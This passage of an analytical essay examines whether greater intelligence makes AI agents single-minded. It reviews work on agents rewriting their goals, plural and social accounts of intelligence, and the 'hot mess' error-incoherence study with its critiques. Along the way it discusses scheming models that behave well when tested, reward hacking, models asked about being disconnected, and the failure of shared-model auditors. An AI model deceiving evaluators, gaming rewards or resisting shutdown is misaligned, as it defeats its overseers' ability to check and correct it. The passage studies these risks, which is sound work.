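Loosemore points out that most of us would call a person insane for proposing to put everyone on dopamine. He accuses Legg and Hutter of replacing the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" with one that would let a machine propose the same thing and still count as superintelligent. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) explain why people find it so hard to agree on a definition. They call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having.

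Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such decisions throughout the definitions of artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine whose intelligence rivals a human's. OpenAI's charter defines it as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work", which treats other work, such as caring for one's own baby, as less important. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested that the machine should be able to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, while other definitions leave out physical tasks. Some researchers consider only what a system achieves, not how, partly because results are easier to measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to make such choices openly and democratically. They object to researchers presenting the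 choices as purely technical, not to the choices themselves.

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals involves a choice to leave out the quality of those goals, even though the definition looks neutral because it favours no particular goal. Suppose two doctors are equally skilled, but one cures her patients while the other keeps his ill so that he can go on charging them. If only success counts, they are equally intelligent. Someone who thinks good judgement about goals is part of intelligence would rate them differently, and no experiment could show which definition is correct.

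The better definition depends on what one wants to know. A patient choosing between the doctors needs to know about their goals as well as their skill, while an engineer predicting whether a machine could break into a bank's computers needs to know only about its skill. Under the broader definition, which requires sensible goals, a highly capable machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would not count as intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous.

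### Agents that change their own goals

An agent sometimes has a reason to change its goal, even judged by the goal it has now. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe several such cases, most of them from game theory. Usually the agent must expect to do better by its old utility function if it adopts a new one, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function.

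Suppose a paperclip maximiser could make 100 paperclips with Alice's wire but only 10 without it. It promises to pay her afterwards, which would use up resources worth 20 paperclips. Once it has the wire, it will end up with 100 paperclips if it cheats her and 80 if it pays. Alice can work this out, so she refuses to hand over the wire.

The machine then rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts the same as losing 50 paperclips. Cheating now scores 100 − 50 = 50 and paying scores 80. Alice inspects the new function, sees that the machine will pay, and hands over the wire. The machine ends up with 80 paperclips instead of 10, so its old goal gave it a good reason to stop caring only about paperclips. Promising to pay while keeping the old function wouldn't have worked, because Alice knew that the machine would then cheat.

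The change has made the machine more trustworthy, but only because honesty benefited it. In other situations a different change would benefit it. Suppose two agents have to agree on how to split $100, and get nothing if they fail. An agent that makes itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both agents do this, they will fail to agree and get nothing.

Complete honesty can also be a handicap. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone (a loss of 0 for the machine), destroy a weak one (a loss of 10), and raid the surrounding fields if it cannot tell which it faces (a loss of 2). If everyone knows that the machine cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence will reveal a weak castle, and its average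 loss will be 5. If everyone knows that it can lie, its announcements carry no information and it loses 2 every time, so it has a reason not to make itself honest.

Threats can change goals as well. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser captured by a more powerful AI devoted to ecosystems. The captor promises to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds if not. The maximiser agrees because this leads to more paperclips. Most people would consider its new goal an improvement, but the maximiser never compared the worth of ecosystems with the worth of paperclips, and the same offer would have persuaded it to adopt a goal of torturing animals.

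A series of such changes can even lead an agent to oppose what it first wanted. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. A powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens to fight them unless they adopt its goal. Fighting would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while agreeing would leave 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. At half a point per item, fighting scores 100 and agreeing 150, so both allies agree. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although each change made sense given the goal it had at the time. It could have prevented this by resolving at the start never to accept a change that was bad for paperclips, but its ally would then have trusted it less.

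These examples count against the idea that an intelligent agent will always keep its final goal. The changes depend partly on intelligence, since a more intelligent agent will better understand what it can gain from others. Miller and colleagues therefore reject a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any intelligence can go with almost any goal in every environment. They accept a weaker version, on which each combination is possible in some environment. They also say that their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the dangers of AI. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would not need anyone's trust, so it would not have this reason to change its goal.

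The pressure on agents to change their goals would be strongest where many equally matched agents compete for scarce resources. If survival depended on slightly better allies or more convincing threats, each agent might have to give up almost all of its original goal to influence the others more effectively. Miller and colleagues think the survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function, unless the agents could agree to limit the competition. The survivors would then share a goal because agents with other goals had died out, whether or not the goal was worth having.

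## Intelligence as balance among many needs and many agents

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The philosopher Patricia Churchland objected that its task was unlike anything an animal faces. AlphaGo only had to win, so it would favour a move with a 99% chance of winning by a single point over one with a 98% chance of winning by thirty, and nothing outside the board could affect the choice. A vixen with cubs has to eat, drink, keep warm, avoid dogs and feed her young, and she can't spend the same hour on all of these. Churchland wrote that creatures with purposes have "competing values and competing opportunities, as well as trade-offs and priorities". Blaise Agüera y Arcas quotes her in his Antikythera chapter and adds that life has no running score and no goal except to keep playing.

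In Antikythera's *Other Minds*, another chapter of the same book, he calls the limitation Churchland noticed single-mindedness. Yet Go commentators praised AlphaGo's play as creative and brilliant, so great skill and a single goal can go together, at least in a board game. Churchland's point is that they can do so there because the game leaves out everything else that could matter.

A utility function can combine many concerns, so her remark doesn't rule out representing the vixen's priorities with one number. She also doesn't claim to know how animals or people settle such conflicts. In *The Nature of Moral Motivation*, Churchland (2019) admits that she doesn't know what reasoning is, only that it can't be completely separate from emotion, as people long supposed it was. Agüera y Arcas offers a fuller account of what living things do instead of maximising.

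### Living within limits

His account starts from the ant described earlier, which has to keep its temperature, water and energy within certain limits at once. Too much of a good thing is also harmful, and an ant that kept eating long after it was full might burst. Agüera y Arcas thinks any quantity in a living system may grow very fast for a while but then has to level off, fall or swing back and forth. Even the human population, which has grown for ten thousand years, will probably peak this century, mainly because people have fewer children as their countries become richer.

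Within the limits, evolution has little to say about what an animal does. One ant may wander more than another, and as long as both stay alive, neither is doing better. Agüera y Arcas compares this freedom to personality. (He notes an exception for animals that live in groups. A bee may die defending its hive, so the limits that matter can be the group's.)

Better prediction gives an animal more of this freedom. Suppose a lizard will die if its body reaches 45°C. If it can judge its temperature only to within 5 degrees, it has to look for shade when it seems to be at 40°C. If it can judge to within 1 degree, it can go on hunting until 44°C. Circus performers and daredevils likewise survive close to the limit of what is safe because they know exactly where that limit is.

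This contradicts the last step of the argument for single-mindedness. Greater intelligence gives an agent more ways to live, but obsession is one of them. Agüera y Arcas mentions financiers who live for their score, and says Lee Sedol lived to play Go until he retired in 2019. A clever obsessive can neglect food, sleep and friends for longer than a foolish one without coming to harm. The account therefore explains why an intelligent agent need not be a monomaniac, but gives no reason to think it won't be one.

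Agüera y Arcas applies the same reasoning to companies, arguing that running out of money is only one way for a company to die. Enron cheated and was caught, and Luddite rebels burned down the Westhoughton Mill in Lancashire in the 1810s. He says both businesses were unusually single-minded about profit. This is his reply to a traditional economist, who might say that a company looks after its customers and obeys the law because this makes the most money in the long run.

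He also argues that a company's long survival fits many other goals equally well. A successful maker of shoddy goods receives more complaints each year as it gains customers, so an observer could conclude that it exists to maximise complaints. This is a good reason not to infer a company's goal from its success, but the company may still have a goal, which an investigator could look for in the minutes of its board meetings.

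### Survival as an objective

A designer could turn these limits into a utility function. It might give 1 point for every year that temperature, water and energy all stay within their limits, and nothing after any of them goes outside. Extra food is then worth nothing to an agent that already has enough, and no amount of food makes up for a lack of water. Two ways of life that are equally safe score the same, however different they are. An agent that maximises the expected value of this function satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so a life within limits is compatible with maximising expected utility.

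However, an agent that maximised this function would not live like an ant. If it has a 1% chance of dying each year, it can expect to live about 100 years. If taking a neighbour's field halves that risk, its life expectancy rises to about 200 years, and if a second field halves the risk again, to about 400. Each halving adds more years than the one before, so the agent has a growing reason to take more. Although the agent's only goal is to keep a few quantities within modest limits, it resembles Bostrom's machine that never stops counting its 32 paperclips.

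A defender of Agüera y Arcas can answer that ants never evolved the goal of maximising their chance of survival. Natural selection eliminated the ants that strayed outside the limits, but didn't favour some of the remaining ants over others. The utility function above would then describe what has happened to ants over millions of years, but not what any ant is trying to do.

This is a good answer for ants, but AI developers often train systems to increase a reward, and they can reward balance. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, describes the problem with four priorities: eating, drinking, playing and sleeping. A program could learn separately how to meet each one in every situation, but it would then have to learn about the world four times. Shuvaev and colleagues instead wrote a single reinforcement learning algorithm that could infer motivational states and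 act on them. Its activity resembled recordings from the ventral pallidum, a part of the brain that drives the desire to eat, drink and sleep. Churchland's criticism therefore applies more to AlphaGo than to learning from reward in general.

### Minds that model other minds

The other half of the rival account concerns other agents. In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika defend the social intelligence hypothesis that human intelligence grew out of the need to understand other people. To find a partner, keep a friend or get help with a child, a person has to work out what others know, want and are likely to do. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind.

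Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point out that primate species with larger brains tend to live in larger troops, and that people with more friends tend to have larger brain areas for theory of mind. Both are correlations, and the first is disputed. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and two colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. As for the second, having many friends could enlarge those brain areas by exercising them.

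Their argument about knowledge is stronger. Nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 fields wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI systems. One question asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. A classicist might answer the first and an ornithologist the second, but Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suspect that a typical person would score close to zero on the whole exam. Humanity knows the answers only because people have divided up the work of learning them.

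They think a single brain divides its work in a similar way. One area of the human cortex specialises in reading, although writing is too recent for evolution to have produced an area for it. They infer that areas of the cortex learn their jobs much as human experts do, and that these areas cooperate without a central controller by learning to predict one another.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas extend this to AI. They think people are almost certainly wrong to expect one enormous mind to improve itself until it surpasses everyone, because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language, for example, let people build on what others had learned without rediscovering it. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the whole economy, so the accounting system was in a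 sense more intelligent than he was.

Evans and colleagues draw their AI evidence from a study that two of them wrote with others. It examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models from early 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering. Evans and colleagues say the models did better on hard problems because their reasoning contained something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections, and not simply because they reasoned for longer. To test whether the debate caused the improvement, the researchers prompted the models to hold such debates and strengthened their tendency to do so. Evans and colleagues also report that models rewarded only for correct answers became more conversational without being trained to.

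If the result holds up, it is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, even inside one model. It is weaker evidence against maximisation, because the debates arose from training on a single measure, accuracy. An agent with one goal could debate with itself from many points of view to achieve that goal, just as a barrister rehearses the other side's case before a trial in order to win.

Understanding others can also lead to cooperation. Agüera y Arcas's group found that artificial agents that model one another cooperate more than classical game theory would suggest, according to an announcement of his talk by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. But however the ability to understand others arose, an agent can also use it to deceive them, as a confidence trickster does. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika acknowledge that theory of mind has this Machiavellian side.

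### Strange intelligence

All four steps of the argument for single-mindedness treat intelligence as something an agent can have more or less of. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that it forms a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they think there are far too many kinds of goals and environments to combine into one score without arbitrary choices.

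Suppose one system scores 9 for programming and 2 for judging people's moods, while another scores 5 for each. If both skills count equally, the first wins 11 to 10. If judging moods counts double, the second wins 15 to 13. A third system that scored 9 and 6 would beat both whatever the weights, so "more intelligent" still has a clear meaning when one system is at least as good as the other at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such cases to be rare when people compare themselves with machines.

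Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI intelligence strange, because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. An image classifier, for example, may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They point out that optical illusions fool people just as badly, though critics often take a mistake like the classifier's as proof that a system isn't really intelligent. A high IQ test score also proves little about a machine's other abilities.

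Strange intelligence makes it harder to infer from a machine's general brilliance what it will want or how far ahead it will plan. But it also weakens one of the main objections to doomsday stories about a clever maniac, which is that anything so good at planning would surely have the sense to question its goal. If abilities can vary as independently as Chilson and Schwitzgebel think, a machine could plan superbly and be a poor judge of what is worth planning for. It also wouldn't have to excel at everything to be dangerous, since a machine that can't fold laundry might still be able to break into a bank.

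### Evolved and designed systems

Agüera y Arcas's examples of balance are mostly things that have lasted, such as ants, ecosystems and old companies. An agent that ignored everything except paperclips might not last as long as these have, but that wouldn't prevent anyone from building it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise point out that living things have evolved needs, whereas an AI system lacks those needs and gets its goals from its makers. Agüera y Arcas also says that AI systems have no such drives. He gives this as a reason not to fear that they will compete with people for food or partners, but it also means that they have no hunger or tiredness to interrupt them.

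His best reply concerns how developers make today's systems. In the *Los Angeles Review of Books* interview *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, Crockett (2025) asked him whether the anxiety about AI was justified. He answered that Bostrom had imagined something like a superintelligent spider, brilliant at games against opponents and impossible to understand. Developers instead achieved general ability by training systems on enormous amounts of human language, and he considers the results very human, down to their mistakes in logic. If he is right, these systems may also have picked up people's many competing concerns.

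Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who call AI the strangest intelligence people have yet met, would probably resist this. Both descriptions could be partly true, because a system might talk like a person and still have a very different pattern of abilities. Human writing describes obsession as well as balance, and Agüera y Arcas notes that chatbots can imitate jealous and controlling people because they have to understand such behaviour. Training on human language makes a balanced system easier to imagine, but the system's behaviour may depend on what developers reward afterwards.

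Another reply is that a single-minded agent would destroy itself. Agüera y Arcas agrees that an AI told to maximise anything without limit would end in disaster, and argues that unlimited growth is impossible in any stable system. But growth can do enormous damage before it stops. Machines that started out covering one square metre of the Earth and doubled their area every month would cover about 7% of the planet's surface after 45 months and all of it after 49. Their growth would then have to stop, as he says, but too late to help anyone who had lived there.

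The agent might not destroy itself. A paperclip maximiser that understood the dangers of rapid growth would grow more slowly if this led to more paperclips in the end. It would look after the mines, power stations and machines it relied on, and people too for as long as it needed them. Agüera y Arcas says that AI systems depend on people, farming and culture even more than humans do. That is true of present systems and gives them a reason to keep people alive, but the reason would disappear if machines learned to run the power stations themselves.

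### Monoculture

Agüera y Arcas calls intelligence an ecology and thinks it declines when one kind of agent crowds out the rest. Agents learn from one another because they know different things and make different mistakes, so they would have nothing new to tell each other if they all became the same.

Variety among auditors helps them catch more fraud. Suppose three auditors each miss 30% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given fraud only 2.7% of the time. If they are copies of one another, they will all miss the same 30%, so the second and third add nothing.

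But this is an argument for different methods, not different goals. A paperclip maximiser could employ geologists, chemists and accountants who disagree about most things but all value paperclips. If their variety made them more productive, the maximiser would have a good reason to preserve it, even while filling the universe with identical paperclips.

A defender can reply that one can't always separate the two. An expert who is free to question everything may begin to question the goal, and a maximiser that forbids this will get less original work. Agüera y Arcas expects any intelligence that keeps developing to drift, branch and mix with others. The maximiser might therefore have to choose between controlling its subordinates and learning from them. This reply seems plausible, but human organisations often get original work from people who share a narrow aim, such as a team of chemists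 looking for a better glue.

A less intelligent system can also displace a more intelligent one. A wheat field has far less variety than the meadow it replaced, but wheat now covers a large part of the world's farmland. Monoculture could spread even if it always made a system less intelligent.

Agüera y Arcas's other reason for valuing variety doesn't depend on how intelligence works. He imagines people dismantling the planet Mercury to build a giant computer that runs an exact copy of the Earth and everyone on it. He thinks this would improve nothing, because the copy adds no new experience, and that something would be lost, because Mercury was interesting too. Someone who measures good by total happiness would have to say instead that the amount of good in the universe had doubled.

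This is a judgement about what is worth having, and many people will agree with him. Someone could share it and still believe that a single-minded superintelligence is possible, and might fear it more as a result. Someone who cared only about total happiness could accept everything he says about how intelligence develops and still want the second Earth. He expects people to regret the loss of variety more as they become wiser, but this would not apply to a paperclip maximiser, which values only paperclips.

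In the interview, he said that differences between people's values are part of what keeps humanity going, and that the idea of one correct set of values for AI is "antihuman". The first claim is descriptive and could turn out to be false if societies with more agreement did better. Even then, a person could stay committed to the second, which is a preference.

### Whether a society can restrain its members

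Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to live among hundreds of billions of AI agents. They doubt that a common way of training models, in which people rate the models' answers, could work for so many agents. They compare this method to a parent correcting a child, and propose relying on institutions as well. A court can work without a judge of perfect character because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury limit what each can do. Similarly, a labour department's AI could check whether a company's hiring program treats people fairly, and a court's AI could check the government's.

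A large number of agents may not provide much variety. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a task, and combine the results. A thousand copies with the same goal could act together like one very large agent. If the company's program and the government's auditor were both built on the same model, the auditor might miss the mistakes it was meant to find.

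Competition can also make agents more single-minded. Agüera y Arcas complains that the present economy measures success by money alone. He retells a thought experiment by the futurist Martin Ford in which aliens arrive and offer to do any job for nothing. A business that refuses to employ them loses to its rivals, and so does a country that bans them. Soon most people have no wages, so nobody can afford what the aliens produce and the economy collapses. Nobody in the story wanted this, and most of the owners may have cared about many things besides profit. Agüera y Arcas proposes that companies and countries agree not to compete in certain ways, as they did over child labour, though he admits that such agreements are hard to reach.

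Cancer shows both the strength and the weakness of such a society. The human body is a society of trillions of cooperating cells, with several ways to stop any cell that begins to multiply without limit. For most people these work for decades. But a single line of cells that escapes them can kill the whole body, and the cancer then dies too, which is too late to help the patient.

Defenders of the plural view can fairly say that human societies have always contained ruthless and obsessive people, and that courts and police have usually restrained them. This works because no criminal is stronger than everyone else combined. It would also work for AI agents if none were stronger than everyone else combined, so the disagreement with Bostrom is largely about whether one agent, or a group of its copies, could become that powerful before the others reacted.

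Evans and colleagues think that fear of a single dominant mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. But their proposal also requires that no agent become powerful enough to ignore the others. A law that barred companies from running systems their auditors couldn't shut down would serve their purpose and also guard against a single dominant mind.

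## What measurements of AI systems show about consistency and single-mindedness

Nobody has built a paperclip maximiser, but researchers can measure whether AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable. Everything an agent with a single goal does should serve that goal, so it should be consistent in at least that way. Two teams have studied consistency in language models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One reports that more capable models' errors are often less consistent, and the other that more capable models have more consistent preferences.

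### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher then at Google, noticed that stories of machines covering the Earth with paperclip factories assume a superintelligent machine would be "supercoherent", with all its behaviour serving one goal. People are apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they contradict themselves, undermine their own plans and change their minds about what they want. He called them a "hot mess", and his hot mess theory holds that entities become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

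*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 15 people that tested whether more intelligent entities are less coherent. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. The raters did not know the hypothesis. Entities that the first group of raters ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence with the second. The pattern also held separately among living creatures, AI models and organisations.

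There were only eleven raters, and *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that they were Sohl-Dickstein's friends. Their rankings are also impressions, and people know far more about the inner conflicts of humans than about those of worms.

The survey's wording matters more than its size. Raters judged how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out that these are different qualities. A thermostat has one simple goal, so it seems more coherent than Google. A woman who runs a bakery, brings up two children and sings in a choir is also harder to sum up than a thermostat, but she isn't necessarily undermining herself, unlike a man who joins a gym every January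 and gives up every February.

The survey may therefore show only that people think intelligent beings have more complicated goals. That would support the critics who say that intelligence doesn't make monomaniacs, but it wouldn't show that intelligent beings work against themselves or that they are harmless. Another commenter suggested that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a human, but that humans are much more dangerous to orcas.

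### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, who is now at the AI company Anthropic, measured consistency instead of relying on impressions. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and compared its mistakes. A model that makes the same mistake every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose mistakes vary between attempts is probably not pursuing any goal in making them.

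Their calculation uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if all the error comes from a consistent mistake, and it approaches 1 if nearly all of it comes from inconsistency.

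In SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks used, an AI agent has to repair a fault in real software, and automatic tests score the repair 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose the agent's repairs pass a certain test in 27 of 30 attempts. The average score is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.01. The total error is the share of failures, 0.10. That leaves a variance of 0.09 and an error-incoherence of 0.9. If the repairs had passed only 3 times in 30, the squared bias would be 0.81, the total error 0.90 and the variance still 0.09, so the error-incoherence would be 0.1.

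With several tests, the measure can distinguish between two agents that fail equally often. Suppose one agent fails each of ten tests one time in ten, while another always passes nine and always fails the tenth. Both fail 10% of the time, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0.9 and the second has 0. An engineer would look for general unreliability in the first agent and a specific fault in the second.

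The other tasks were multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers difficult science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge, as well as questions about safety, such as how a model would feel about people disconnecting it. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula that compares the probabilities a model gives to each option. Other versions they tried gave similar results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba, all released in the first half of 2025.

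The calculation assumes that the answer keys are correct. If a key is wrong, a model that consistently gives the right answer will seem consistently wrong.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned before answering or, in SWE-bench, by how many actions it took. The clearest finding was that error-incoherence tended to rise with length in every model and on every kind of task.

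Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this, but on SWE-bench difficulty alone probably doesn't. If every test became harder to pass, error-incoherence would fall, as it did in the example when passes dropped from 27 to 3. It rose instead, so inconsistency must have grown faster than failure as a whole.

Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question by splitting them into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had a much higher error-incoherence. In an extreme example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. They chose this question because it showed some of the greatest variation in the set.

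*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes a different explanation for this comparison. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make almost any of them seem right. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. This explanation fits the multiple-choice results well. It fits SWE-bench less easily because an agent there has no list of answers to choose from, though a long series of edits can also lead to a wider range of programs than a short one.

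Long reasoning seems to be more a symptom of inconsistency than its cause. When Hägele and colleagues set the models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning made the models erratic, error-incoherence should have risen. Perhaps a model tends to reason for longer when it is wavering between answers.

### Averaging several attempts

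Developers can remove much of the inconsistency by ensembling, which means running a model several times and averaging its answers. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same.

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10, which gives an error-incoherence of about 0.67. If its developers average ten answers at a time, the variance drops to 0.01 and the error-incoherence to about 0.17. A company that can afford to run its model ten times per question can therefore make an erratic system err mainly in a single direction, without changing the model.

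Hägele and colleagues point out that ensembling, or averaging several attempts, is often impossible in the world because nobody can undo an action and try again. A surgeon cannot operate on the same patient ten times and average the results, but ten surgeons can discuss the case beforehand. Ten copies of a model could likewise compare plans before any of them acts. Ensembling would then help least with mistakes made in carrying out a plan.

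### Larger models

The hot mess theory is about intelligence, and Hägele and colleagues used model size as a rough substitute for it. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard MMLU questions.

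Hägele and colleagues also trained small goal-seeking models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves in small steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that these models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

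Error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, can rise even when answers vary less, so a rise is easy to misread as more erratic behavior. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10. Its total error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. A larger model has 0.05 of each, so its total error is 0.10 and its error-incoherence is 0.05/0.10 = 0.50. The larger model's error-incoherence is twice as high, although it has less of both kinds of error.

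### The dispute over what the ratio means

RobertM, whose post started the LessWrong discussion, made this his main complaint. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error would be variance, so it would count as extremely incoherent, but he saw no reason to conclude that it couldn't pursue a goal against his interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

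A commenter compared the paper to a mistake described in the 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity": a researcher names a technical quantity after something familiar, measures the quantity, and announces discoveries about the familiar thing.

One of Hägele's co-authors accepted part of this criticism, agreeing that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence and that the word "coherence" had confused readers, since it can also mean making few errors or making related errors within a single attempt. In the paper's abstract, "error-incoherence" has replaced "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for a hasty blog post about the paper and revised the post, but he defended the paper.

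He replied that he would be much happier with RobertM's imaginary model than with one whose errors were mostly bias, because if the imaginary model pursued unintended goals, they would differ between copies or change over time. This is a fair answer for two models with the same total error. But the imaginary model is reassuring mainly because its total error is so small, which the ratio doesn't measure.

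RobertM also objected that a consistent mistake need not come from a wrong goal. A pupil who always writes "recieve" may not know the correct spelling, or may be misspelling the word on purpose to stay in an easier class. Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction confusing and answered that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would reliably bring about an outcome that its developers didn't want. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that a biased model is scheming. A scheming model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would also show very little error of either kind during testing.

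Inconsistent errors are just as hard to interpret. The fugitive at the three bridges chose at random because this was the best way to achieve his one goal, but a researcher who recorded only which bridge he took would have called him incoherent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related complaint that the measure combines several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

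RobertM thought that most of the experiments showed either no change or greater coherence in larger models. He noted that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main settings, the survey and the miniature goal-seeker, showed a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence. The third, with ordinary language models, gave mixed results. The evidence therefore supports Sohl-Dickstein's more modest claim that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, but not the original theory that it makes behaviour less coherent.

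### Whether the findings extend to superintelligence

RobertM was most critical of the conclusions about the future. Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced systems fail at difficult tasks, they will more often cause accidents than steadily pursue a goal nobody gave them. RobertM quoted the blog post's example of such an accident, in which an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown.

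One of their reasons is mathematical. A language model produces a sequence of words or actions, each depending on those before it, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of this kind steadily optimise anything. RobertM replied, with help from a Claude model, that the fraction that write grammatical English is also vanishingly small, yet training produces systems that do. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that developers have to work to produce every such property, so they shouldn't expect steady optimisation to appear without that work.

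RobertM had already argued that companies are working very hard to make models coherent. Another participant found it strange to suggest that capable agents become less coherent when the whole industry is trying to extend the task lengths that METR measures. Sohl-Dickstein thought this confused reducing errors with making the remaining errors consistent, because companies train their models to do the first but don't try to control the second. This is largely right about training, but companies do care whether errors are consistent when they sell a product. A bank can plan more easily around an assistant that always mishandles one type of form than around one that occasionally mishandles any type.

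Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen goals. They believe their own tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they worry that it would come to account for most of the error as models improve, because better models would make fewer mistakes of other kinds. A clumsy version of the robot vacuum cleaner might rarely manage to empty its bag and collect the same dirt again for more points, while an expert one would do so every time. Their results are therefore compatible with the fear that a capable system would consistently pursue the wrong goal if its training had rewarded that goal.

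### Newer studies of consistency

More recent studies have run stronger models repeatedly but have not split their errors in the same way. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 1,000 attempts at SWE-bench, with agents built on four models each trying 50 tasks five times. Claude's behaviour varied least between attempts and Llama's most, as in an earlier test with questions that required looking up facts. Claude also solved 58% of an initial set of ten tasks, compared with 32% for GPT-5 and 4% for Llama.

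*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 attempts at tasks in which an agent has to use a series of software tools. The commercial models chose much the same series each time, while Llama 3.3 was less consistent on ambiguous tasks. Greater consistency was associated with more correct answers. But the tools returned the same results on every attempt, so agents might well vary more in real use.

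These studies suggest that better agents behave more consistently overall, which is compatible with high error-incoherence. An agent that passes each test on 98% of attempts and fails at random on the others does the same thing almost every time, yet its error-incoherence is 0.98. The studies measure consistency across successes as well as failures, so an agent can become more consistent by succeeding more often.

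Even recent models can get very different results when they repeat a long task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in real business software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the same staff grievance three times, and its results varied widely. A small random difference early on, such as which application the agent opens first or whether it retries a failed step, can change the rest of its work. ByteDance's Doubao, however, scored just 0.10 on all three attempts at an expenses task, which looks more like a consistent fault.

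*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) gives evidence in the other direction. It divided wrong answers to factual questions into those a model repeats when asked again and those it doesn't. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more, so their errors were more consistent overall. The two results may not conflict, since answering a factual question takes little reasoning, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models err more consistently on easy questions.

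### Asking models what they prefer

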